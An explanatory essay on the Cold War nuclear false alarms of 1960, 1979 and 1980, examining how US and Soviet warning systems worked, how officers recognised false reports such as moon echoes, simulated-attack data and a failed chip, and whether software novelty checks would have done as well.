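# The nuclear false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1983 and 1995 as tests of human and machine recognition of unfamiliar sensor conditions

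## How did warning systems turn sensor readings into an alarm, and what counts as an unfamiliar condition?

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that detects missiles before they reach their targets. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War, and Russia inherited most of the Soviet one. Warning gives a government time to get bombers off the ground, move leaders to safety and, if it chooses, fire its own missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. The last option is called launch on warning. It is dangerous because the warning can be a false alarm, a report of an attack when there is none.

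In October 1960 a US radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and raised a false alarm. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live US screens. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds set off a Soviet satellite warning, and in January 1995 Russian radars tracked a Norwegian research rocket that moved much like a submarine-launched missile. People rejected the report each time. In 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter to expect more false alerts but to trust the "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, according to memoranda in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Whether the four cases support Brown's confidence, and whether a program that watches for unfamiliar input would have done as well, depends on who received what information and how many minutes they had to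 think about it.

### Radar and infrared satellites

Missile warning began with radar. A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. A computer uses successive echoes to calculate an object's height, speed and path, and where it would land (the impact prediction). The first US missile warning radar network was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), whose first site began operating at Thule, Greenland, in October 1960. Such radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, put radar detection at roughly the halfway point, which leaves about 15 minutes before impact.

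Infrared satellites detect missiles at launch by the heat of their exhaust. The United States began orbiting its Defense Support Program satellites around 1970, which increased the possible warning time to between 25 and 30 minutes. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a line of roughly 6,000 detectors that sweeps across the image of the earth every ten seconds. The system compares the detected signals with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, but the atmosphere and the ground produce similar signatures. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, called the balance between missing a launch and overwhelming operators with irrelevant detections "a continuing problem".

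Soviet Oko satellites viewed the US missile fields from high over northern Europe at a grazing angle, near the edge of the earth's disc, so that a climbing missile soon stood out against black space instead of the bright earth. The satellites were on combat duty from 1982, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Forden and colleagues believe that filters also limited the light to bands around 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where exhaust gases glow strongly and the atmosphere absorbs most reflected sunlight. This delayed detection, because the atmosphere also hides the missile until it has risen 10 to 15 kilometres (at the shorter wavelength) or 30 to 40 kilometres (at the longer). The sun could still cause false alarms despite the grazing view.

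The two satellite systems also differed in what operators on the ground could check. Oko satellites sent down nearly whole images, so operators could look at the picture as well as the computer's result. The US satellites removed most of the background on board and, according to Forden and colleagues, transmitted about half a percent of the data they collected.

Warning satellites detect heat and radars detect moving objects, so an attack has to be inferred from their readings. Sunlit cloud can trigger a satellite alert but produces no missile track on radar, while a dead satellite can trigger a radar alert but has no burning engine for a warning satellite to detect. Both countries therefore planned to confirm a report from one kind of sensor with the other, which US officers called dual phenomenology. Borning judged that simultaneous false alerts from both were very unlikely in normal circumstances.

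That judgement seems right, but confirmation has gaps. In 1960 no warning satellite was in service to confirm a radar report. Confirmation also takes time, because radar cannot check a satellite's report until the missile comes over the horizon. And it does not protect against a fault in a computer that receives data from both sensors, because false data there can look like reports from both. In that case someone has to check the sensors directly.

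### From the sensor to the president

The disarmament group Global Zero (2020) drew up a minute-by-minute timeline of a Russian launch. In it, the engines burn for four to seven minutes, and a US satellite detects the exhaust after about one minute. Computers then need a few minutes to turn the raw readings into a report. The report goes to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America from a command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Three other posts receive the same information: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland.

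Around 1980, the satellites and the newer radars that watched for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results on. Duty officers at the other posts could therefore compare NORAD's version of a submarine attack with the direct sensor data, and a mismatch would show that something was wrong. Brown defended the degree of automation in a memorandum to Carter, published by the National Security Archive. He argued that missiles fly so fast that only a "semi automated" system can combine the sensor data in time, and acknowledged that its automated parts may produce ambiguous indications.

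When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, officers at the four posts began a formal telephone conference. These conferences had three levels, and Hart and Goldwater counted how many were held at each level.

| Conference | Who took part | Held from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine; 147 on possible threats to North America |
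| Threat Assessment | More senior people too, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the president | None (and none before) |

The routine conferences dealt with natural phenomena, harmless launches and changes to the sensors. The other 147 dealt with possible threats, about one every four days, none of which was an attack. Duty officers of that period therefore had a lot of practice at dismissing alarms and none at confirming an attack. It is hard to say how far these figures hold for other years. The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the public data on the US conferences, and on their Soviet and Russian equivalents, as limited.

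Until June 1980, the SAC duty officer had instructions to send bomber crews to their aircraft on any indication of attack, without waiting for a conference, because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape. A Missile Display Conference ended when the NORAD commander judged that there was no threat, but the bombers' engines might already be running by then.

Estimates of the time available for judgement depend on which decision is being timed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) gives military personnel three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, estimated in 1979 that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, as a colleague later recalled. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, gives the president "at most twelve". These figures all assume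 a large attack by long-range missiles, and an attack from a submarine close to the coast would leave less time.

### The Soviet procedure

Moscow had less time than Washington to assess a warning. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated how long before impact each side would have reports from both satellites and radars. The United States would have them 20 to 25 minutes before impact in most scenarios, compared with 15 to 17 minutes for Russia, or only 10 in some scenarios, because US submarines can fire from nearby and Russian radars are close to the targets they protect. These estimates are for the forces of about 2005, but the Soviet Union had the same geography and also lacked radars far forward of its territory.

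Soviet planners made their forces less dependent on warning. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs how satellite alarms were passed up the chain of command. An alarm began at Serpukhov-15, the satellite command centre south-west of Moscow, and went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the main command centre of the Air Defense Forces, and then to the General Staff, which alone could act on it. The lower posts sent their assessments along with the alarm. Some alarms apparently also travelled up the chain automatically, in which case the General Staff could receive the computer's warning before the officer at Serpukhov-15 had assessed it.

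If the General Staff accepted the alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call among the top leadership, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. These leaders could then issue what Podvig calls the preliminary command, which made the Soviet system physically able to carry out a launch order, something it could not do in peacetime. Because this command did not order a launch, Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high". The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which it expected to come from nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. Only after that could the leadership decide whether to launch.

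On this account, one duty officer's wrong judgement could still be corrected at several later stages, the last of which was checking whether a nuclear explosion had occurred. However, the preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it had evidence of nuclear explosions and had established that the leadership was lost. Podvig cites Soviet documents which show that the leadership never put a fully automatic version of this arrangement into operation, although Western writers have often described it as an automatic "dead hand". The equipment would also have allowed a true launch on warning if the leaders had wanted one.

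The evidence for this account of the Soviet chain is much thinner than for the American one. Hart and Goldwater worked from official briefings within months of the events they investigated. Podvig says that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents and that most of what is known comes from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. For the preliminary command and the wait for detonations, he relies heavily on one book by Valery Yarynich, whose terms he partly redefines. He qualifies many steps with "it is possible" or "it is believed". The outline fits what else he knows of Soviet strategy, which assumed that enough missiles would survive a first strike to retaliate, but nobody has been able to check it against the operating orders.

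### Three places where a condition can be unfamiliar

In these cases, an unfamiliar condition is a state of the world, the sensor or the data path that the designers of the warning software did not provide for. The moon counts as unfamiliar, although everyone at Thule had seen it, because, as Borning puts it, nobody had thought about it when specifying how the system should act. A real attack does not count as unfamiliar, although no operator has ever witnessed one, because the designers built the software to report it.

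An unfamiliar condition can be a real object outside the warning system. On 3 October 1979, a US radar at Mount Hebo that watched for submarine-launched missiles picked up an old rocket body in a low orbit that was about to decay, and the system generated a false report of a launch and an impact. The radar had measured a real object, but the software misclassified it. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 is another example.

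In other cases, an optical or radar effect in the sensor makes an ordinary scene look like a missile. The sunlit clouds of 1983 are the standard example. The moon is harder to classify, because it is a real object but only a very powerful radar would register it as a nearby one.

A false alarm can also start in the data path after the sensor, when no missiles are in flight and every instrument is working. During an official's visit to a Soviet radar site in the Far East on 13 January 1978, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre up to the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. Hardware can also cause a false alarm without human error, as a faulty chip at NORAD did in June 1980.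 NORAD spokesmen guessed that computer and communications faults produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before that June.

Where an error arises determines which check can reveal it. A second kind of sensor can show that an apparent missile launch is only sunlight on clouds, but it would also detect a research rocket, which has a real engine and follows a real track. To tell that the rocket is not a missile, an officer needs outside information, such as a launch notice, and to recognize training data, he needs to know where the numbers came from.

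Borning observed in 1987 that a computer system will typically not indicate that something has gone wrong and that it has exceeded its limits. A novelty check is a program meant to provide that signal. It scores how far an input differs from the data used to build the warning software and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold.

### Rejecting a report and identifying its cause

An officer would learn from a flag of that sort that the input is odd, but not whether an attack is under way or what produced the reading. People on duty also have to answer those two questions, and accounts of the false alarms tend to treat them as one, as if an officer who rejected the report must have known what was wrong.

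In June 1980, warning displays showed missiles that the sensors had not detected. In the early hours of 3 June, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's screen then cleared, but later showed land-based missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

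None of these reasons depended on knowing that a chip had failed. The alarm was rejected within minutes, but engineers took weeks to identify the cause. NORAD constantly sent its partners a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a failing circuit in the machine that prepared the messages had been replacing some of the zeros with twos. This explanation remained slightly uncertain. The senators report that NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June by running the same configuration, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. NORAD's commander later admitted that its engineers could not replicate the precise failure in the 1979 case either.

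An officer can correctly reject a report without knowing what caused it. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, but Podvig writes that the rest recognised the order as an error, though nothing in the account suggests they knew what had malfunctioned. Presumably they rejected the order because it made no sense in peacetime and came from equipment with a poor reputation.

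Rejecting an alarm on such grounds is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that an officer can recognise unfamiliar conditions. An officer who distrusts every alarm will correctly reject every false one, but would also dismiss a real one. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern. They praised the controllers for recognising the bad data of June 1980, but asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

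## How was the rising moon found not to be an attack in 1960?

On 5 October 1960 the moon rose over Greenland and set off alarm level five, then the highest level, at NORAD's command post in Colorado. The BMEWS site at Thule had reached its initial operating date four days earlier. The fullest official account is Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the US Air Defense Command that the Air Force has since declassified. Ray writes that the lower of Thule's two radar fans registered a penetration first, and the upper fan registered one 20 minutes later as the moon climbed. No impact predictions followed, so NORAD personnel treated the alarm as false.

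A second official history, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), also reports that the computers predicted no impact points. The Institute for Defense Analyses wrote this Top Secret study for the Pentagon. The study adds that SAC, too, treated the alarm as false. It mentions echoes in only one of the fans and says a later investigation found that the moon was responsible. Neither history describes anyone at NORAD thinking of the moon during the alarm.

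These two accounts may not be independent, since both seem to rest on Air Force reporting. A command's own historian also has little reason to dwell on confusion in the command post. But both accounts were written for readers with security clearances, so their writers had less need to reassure anyone than a press office would.

### What Thule could and could not measure

The Air Force expected nature to cause false alarms, and in November 1957 it required a system that would reject those due to meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The moon does not appear in Ray's summary of that requirement.

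Thule had four fixed detection radars, each with a reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, which together covered an arc of 160 degrees. Each radar produced one fan-shaped beam at an elevation of 3.5 degrees and another at 7 degrees. A missile rising from the Soviet Union would pass through the lower beam and then the upper one. The computer used the two crossings and the time between them to predict the point of impact to within a radius of 300 miles.

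The original plan called for three fans on each detection radar and, at Thule, three tracking radars, steerable dishes that could follow a single suspicious object. According to Ray, the trackers were meant to supply data for impact prediction and reduce the rate of false alarms. A Defense Department spending limit removed the third fan and postponed the trackers. Work on the first tracker at Thule began in October 1960, the month of the alarm, and ended in July 1961. When the moon rose, the site therefore had no instrument for examining whatever had crossed the fans more closely.

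Other parts of the system were also unfinished at the time of the alarm. The data links between Thule and NORAD were not complete until December 1960. The Air Force declared the site ready for manual operation on 31 December and for automatic operation on 30 January 1961. Some 700 employees of the contractor, RCA, ran the site until 1962. Ray does not say whether any of this made the officers in Colorado more sceptical. It probably did, since an alarm is much easier to disbelieve in an unfinished system's first week than a year later.

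The alarm reached its highest level even though the computers had predicted no impacts. The two were separate items on NORAD's display, and Ray does not explain how the system set the level. In *BMEWS*, an online memoir by a radar technician at the site, McManus (1996) writes that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings (shifts in an echo's frequency caused by motion) did not fit the computer's model of a missile, but the sheer number of echoes overwhelmed the system. This could explain the high alarm level. However, McManus had only just left the Air Force when Thule opened, so he was apparently repeating what others had told him.

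### How the moon can appear at the range of a missile

A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so an echo that returns after 20 milliseconds comes from an object 3,000 kilometres away. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds. If the computer had matched that echo to the pulse that caused it, the object would have appeared at the moon's distance.

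But a search radar of this kind sends out a series of pulses, and the computer normally attributes each echo to the latest pulse. This works as long as every echo returns before the next pulse leaves. Ray gives the detection radars a range of 2,500 nautical miles (4,630 kilometres). An echo from that distance takes about 31 milliseconds to return, so the pulses had to be at least that far apart for the radar to measure range without ambiguity. With an interval near that minimum, the radar would send about 80 more pulses before the moon's echo came back. The echo would then arrive a few milliseconds after one of those later pulses, and the computer would treat it as that pulse's echo from a much closer object.

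The apparent range is what remains of the true distance D after subtracting as many whole steps as possible, where one step is the distance that the radar can cover between two pulses:

apparent range = D − n × (cT / 2)

Here c is the speed of light, T is the interval between pulses and n is the largest whole number that does not make the result negative. Neither official history gives Thule's interval. If it was exactly 31 milliseconds, each step was 4,647 kilometres, 82 steps fit into the 384,000 kilometres to the moon, and the moon would have appeared about 3,000 kilometres away.

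That figure is only an illustration, because the result is extremely sensitive to both inputs. If the moon were 3,000 kilometres further away, a change of less than one per cent, its apparent range would fall to about 1,300 kilometres. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular article from Today I Found Out, reports that the computer placed the objects 3,500 kilometres away. That distance is possible, but nobody can check it without the exact pulse interval and the hour of the alarm.

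The speed would have been wrong for a missile whatever the interval was. A missile in mid-flight moves at several kilometres per second. The distance to the rising moon changes mainly because the earth's rotation carries the radar towards it, and this far north the rotation moves the radar at only about 0.1 kilometres per second. The computer would have registered an object at a missile's range that was hardly getting closer, which fits McManus's remark about the speeds.

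### The 20 minutes between the fans

The delay between crossing the first fan and the second also distinguishes the moon from a missile. At a distance of 3,000 kilometres, fans 3.5 degrees apart are separated by about 180 kilometres in height. A missile climbing at two or three kilometres per second covers that in 60 to 90 seconds.

The moon rises because the earth turns, at 15 degrees an hour, but at high latitudes most of the moon's apparent motion is sideways. It climbs at roughly 15 degrees an hour multiplied by the cosine of the latitude and the sine of the compass bearing. Ray places the site 927 miles from the North Pole, which is a latitude of about 76.6 degrees, with a cosine of 0.23. So the moon climbs at most about 3.5 degrees an hour, when it is due east, and needs about an hour to get from one fan to the other, about three times as long as the 20 minutes Ray gives.

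The width of the beams might explain the difference, but only if Ray's 20 minutes run from the last report in the lower fan to the first in the upper one. If they run from the first report in the lower fan to the first in the upper one, the width brings both reports forward by the same amount. By a standard rule of thumb, a reflector 165 feet high at Thule's frequency of about 425 megahertz produces a beam about one degree thick, and the moon is half a degree across. The moon would then climb only about two degrees between the last lower report and the first upper one, which takes some 35 minutes. For the gap to be 20 minutes, each beam would have to detect the moon across nearly two degrees. That is conceivable, because the moon is so large that its echo would be thousands of times stronger than a warhead's at the edge of the radar's range, strong enough to register in the weak outer edges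 of the beam.

The figure therefore fits one reading of Ray's sentence, though not the most natural one. It may also be a poor estimate that ended up in the files. Which explanation is right hardly matters for telling the moon from a missile, since 20 minutes is more than ten times too long for a missile.

NORAD could not safely wait for that clue, however. Ray puts the warning time from BMEWS at 15 to 37 minutes, so in a real attack the first warheads might have landed before the 20 minutes were up. The missing impact predictions were informative much sooner. A missile that had crossed the lower fan would have reached the upper one within a minute or two, and a predicted impact point should have followed almost at once. Ray does not say how long NORAD took to decide.

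### The popular versions

Later accounts add names, dialogue and tension, and they disagree about the size of the apparent attack. The earliest with a firm date, the Washington Star article *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), describes a false signal of one missile. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a CBS dramatisation broadcast while Kennedy was president, gives more than a hundred objects. Today I Found Out gives nearly 1,000 missiles, and McManus gives thousands of warnings. Some of these figures may be counts of echoes and others of supposed missiles, but the number seems to have grown with retelling.

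The claim that the system was "99.9 percent" certain of an attack appears in Borning's 1987 article, and Wright repeated it in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). Neither official history contains the figure, which may be someone's explanation of what alarm level five meant. It is weak evidence because it comes from a secondary source published 27 years after the event. If a display did show it, the percentage can only have reflected the possibilities the designers had provided for, which is why writers on software like the story.

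The best-known account centres on Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD. According to Today I Found Out, Slemon asked the intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, learned that he was at the United Nations in New York, and concluded that Moscow would not attack a city with its own leader in it. Khrushchev was in New York that week, but the article gets other details wrong. It places NORAD inside Cheyenne Mountain, although in 1960 the command was at Ent Air Force Base. It says Slemon noticed that the radars in Alaska and England could not confirm the attack, but the Alaskan radar opened in 1961 and the English one in 1963. It also says he reasoned that the Soviet Union was known to have only four intercontinental missiles. This sounds like hindsight, because the BMEWS plan was based on intelligence estimates that Moscow would be able to launch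 100 by 1960.

Slemon may well have asked about Khrushchev, and it would have been a sensible question, but the exchange is only plausible until a first-hand source confirms it. Whether he did somewhat affects how much skill the case shows. An officer who asks about Khrushchev uses knowledge of the world that no radar could supply, while one who notices that the impact display is empty applies a simple rule that a program could also apply.

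In some retellings, NORAD tried to call Thule and found that the cable had been cut. These accounts probably combine separate events. Ray lists fishing trawlers cutting submarine cables as a different problem, from about the time of the satellite false alarms of 1961. Fryklund describes a more frightening failure late that year, during the Berlin crisis. At five one morning, a signal at SAC headquarters showed that something was wrong with BMEWS, which could have meant that an attack had destroyed the radars. The lines to Colorado Springs were dead as well. The SAC commander, General Thomas Power, ordered the alert bombers to the runways. Communications returned after about four minutes, and the bombers stayed on the ground. The back-up lines all ran through one point, where the fault had occurred.

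The story that an officer looked out of the window and saw the moon has the weakest sourcing of all the accounts. It appears in anonymous retellings online, and none of them names him. In another account, the discovery was made by Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the BMEWS project for RCA and later ran NASA's programme to land people on the moon. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, colleagues got Holmes out of bed in New Jersey and described the signals over the telephone, and he realised what had happened. Holmes was certainly in a position to work it out, and the article was written within a few years of the event. But the moon had been full the day before the alarm, and a moon one day past full rises close to sunset. Sunset at Thule in early October is mid-afternoon in Colorado and around five or six in the evening in New Jersey. If Holmes was in bed, either he had gone to bed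 very early or his colleagues called him well after the alarm.

Time also describes a "frantic flap" and bombers waiting on the runways, and Wright notes that some accounts describe calm checking while others describe panic. Both could be partly true. Fryklund, who had Pentagon sources, writes that SAC responded quickly but stopped well short of war. In later years, SAC sent crews to their aircraft before anyone had assessed a warning. If it already did so in 1960, there would have been alarm at the air bases even while officers at NORAD were discounting the report.

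### The fix, and the next false alarms

According to Ray, engineers applied a permanent fix that stopped moon returns from reaching the computer. Wainstein and colleagues call it improved gating, which means filtering out unwanted signals. McManus says the device, which the technicians called the Moon Gater, shifted the frequency of the receivers every one and a half seconds. An echo from a missile returns within about 31 milliseconds, almost always before the next shift. An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the receiver has changed frequency once or twice. For this to work, the transmitter presumably had to shift as well, and the equipment had to rotate through at least three frequencies. With only two, many of the moon's echoes would have arrived when the receiver was back on their frequency.

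The operators switched the Gater on when they expected the moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors, which they could predict from an almanac. It left the receivers slightly out of tune, which made reception slightly poorer, and lights in the monitoring room turned from green to yellow.

More false alarms followed within months. Electrical interference at the site produced reports in a single fan, and again NORAD took no drastic action. Investigators traced the interference to vehicles driving near the reflectors and to signal generators used to service the receivers. The remedy was to control these sources rather than change the warning software. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to vehicles allowed into the reflector areas, and technicians could use the generators only inside closed, screened rooms.

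The next false alarms came from satellites and their fragments, and they involved both fans at Thule and at the second BMEWS site, at Clear in Alaska. These objects resembled missiles more closely than the moon did, because they were actually within range, moved at several kilometres per second and could cross both fans in quick succession. However, their paths did not come down on North America. In July 1961 engineers installed a modification at both sites that kept satellite data from raising alarms. The modification did not cover radars outside the network, and in 1979 a decaying rocket body produced the false launch report at Mount Hebo.

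## How did NORAD find in 1979 that the attack on its screens was simulated?

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet missile attack, but the sensors had detected nothing unusual, unlike in October 1960, when the false alarm began with real radar echoes. Engineers had been testing NORAD's new 427M computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulated data had reached the live displays. Officers rejected the alarm in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, took off in response.

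The fullest account from the time is a top-secret report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979), the military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the report to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* less than two weeks after the alarm. Because Brown wanted to reassure Carter, the facts he reports are more reliable than his conclusions.

### The six minutes

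The warning system automatically sent the simulated attack to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defence Secretary Francis Pym told the British Parliament that it registered at the BMEWS station at Fylingdales and at British operations centres (Hansard, 1979). A headline in a second National Security Archive collection, published in 2020, gives the number of missiles as 1,400. Brown mentions more than 200 submarine-launched missiles among them.

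Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the attack as false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, because some of the sensors sent them data directly. Staff at NORAD noticed after about a minute. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 submarine missiles. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference concluded that the warning was false. Pym said the error came to light "within seconds" and the Americans confirmed it within a minute. He was probably describing the first doubts, while Brown was describing the conference's formal decision.

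According to the Archive's 2020 headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This conflicts with Brown's report and with the fact that nobody called a Missile Attack Conference. The headline may be missing the word "no" before "attack".

Sources also disagree on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says both forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown was in a better position to know than either source, and Carter could easily have checked with SAC. But until June 1980 SAC's duty officer had instructions to send bomber crews to their aircraft on any indication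 of attack. Perhaps the officer saw the discrepancies soon enough to avoid sending them, or perhaps Brown's report is incomplete.

### The "wrong tape"

Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded an exercise tape into a computer by mistake. Wright repeated the story in 2015. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion, because the simulation was part of a test of the 427M computers and its output moved to the regular warning display for reasons nobody has explained.

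There probably was a test tape. Pym spoke of one that the Americans had "incorrectly transmitted", and the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had been sent out by mistake. The claim that a technician picked up the wrong tape is doubtful.

NORAD investigated for four months. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that the failure had occurred in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. Investigators could not reproduce precisely how it had failed, even in a last test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

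Brown had told Carter in November that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody would be allowed to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days.

The first case, on 5 March 1980, involved a new radar on the Pacific coast that was not yet in service. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), two simulated attacks ran correctly, but in a third test the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real. NORAD convened a conference a minute later and dismissed the report. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, said the original mistake was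 made at Buckley, in Colorado, which had given the station the wrong instruction.

The test of 6 March did little harm because the people who received the false data already knew that a test was running. The organisers had notified all participants 72 hours earlier, switched on warning lights and kept a telephone line open. In the Soviet false alarm of January 1978, which also came from training data, the higher command centres had no such notice.

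### What the officers noticed

Brown mentions "many quickly identifiable anomalies" but describes only launches that were missing from the sensor data. He does not suggest that the attack itself looked odd. It was meant to look real, so a novelty check on the data would probably have passed it.

Officers therefore compared the report with what the sensors were detecting and rejected the alarm. If more than a thousand missiles had been on their way, working satellites would have detected the launches. But a sensor that detects nothing may be broken or destroyed. In 1961 SAC alerted its bombers because it had lost contact with BMEWS. In 1979 the officers knew that the satellites and their data links were working, so they could treat the absence of detected launches as evidence that there was no attack.

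How confident they were is harder to establish. At a briefing in December 1979, Senator Gary Hart asked NORAD officers why nobody had informed the president. They answered that almost from the outset NORAD officials had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. This answer best defended their decision, and they gave it weeks after learning that there had been no attack. It also does not fit easily with Brown's statement that the display was not immediately recognisable as false.

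The claim is consistent with the launch of the fighters, since an officer who thinks an alarm is probably false can still launch aircraft. If "almost from the outset" means after a minute or so, the claim also agrees with Brown's account of when the discrepancies appeared. It is reasonable evidence that NORAD's doubts came early, but little evidence of how strong they were in the first minute, when the staff had only the display to go on.

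Official accounts of the incident were not always reliable. The State Department told NATO that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, found that there had been no such alert.

### Random digits in June 1980

The false alarms of June 1980 were easier to recognise. The failing chip put stray twos into NORAD's test messages, so the command posts received inconsistent numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, records the numbers displayed on 3 June. SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200, and after six minutes 2,020. The Pentagon's display remained empty for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already, which people in the building could see was false.

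NORAD's own screen showed none of this because its data came by a different route. When SAC called to ask about the missiles, the NORAD staff could not see what their computer was transmitting.

On 28 May, SAC's display had shown a warning of 2,020 missiles for six seconds. A talking paper by Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, lists what the incidents of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June had in common: the same computer configuration, sudden large counts such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020, and different indications at different centres. After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch a repetition, but it failed to stop the false warning on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

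In November, the same coherent attack appeared at all the command posts, so comparing screens would not have exposed the error. Only the direct sensor data could show that the attack was false. In June, officers could also see that the displays differed between posts and that the numbers were absurd.

Yet the alarm of 3 June lasted 32 minutes, more than five times as long as the one in November, though the officers were no less certain. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown told Carter that the command centres had recognised the indications as false within two or three minutes, but the chip kept producing new numbers while they looked for the source. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer eventually called a Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standard procedure, the conference unintentionally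 led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about the 1979 alarm comes from Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, who heard it from Brzezinski and published it in 1996. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the attack and to check that SAC was launching its bombers. Odom called again to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

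Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which suggests that the call came in November 1979, the date the National Security Archive used in 2012. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The article at Global Issues has much of the same wording as Kimball but gives the date as November. The times of the alarms help to decide between the two dates.

| Date in Washington | Time of the alarm or conference | What caused the report |
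|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | 4:00 a.m. | Rocket body falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | "Morning", according to press reports | Simulated attack |
| 14 March 1980 | 9:32 p.m. | Soviet training launches |
| 3 June 1980 | 2:26 a.m. | Failed chip |
| 6 June 1980 | 3:38 p.m. | The same chip |

A time of 3 a.m. fits 3 June best. The Pentagon's display first showed missiles at about 2:38 a.m., and the conference ended at about 2:58. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report, gives the time of the November alarm only as "yesterday morning", which could include 3 a.m. but would be an odd way to describe the middle of the night. UPI (2019) reports that analysts saw the missiles at 3 a.m. on 9 November, but that hour may well have come from the story about Brzezinski.

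The figure of 2,200 also points to June, because it contains only twos and zeros, as do all the counts that Brown lists for 3 June. The first figure, 250, does not fit this pattern and is closer to the 200 or so submarine missiles of November. Three telephone calls are also easier to fit into half an hour than into six minutes.

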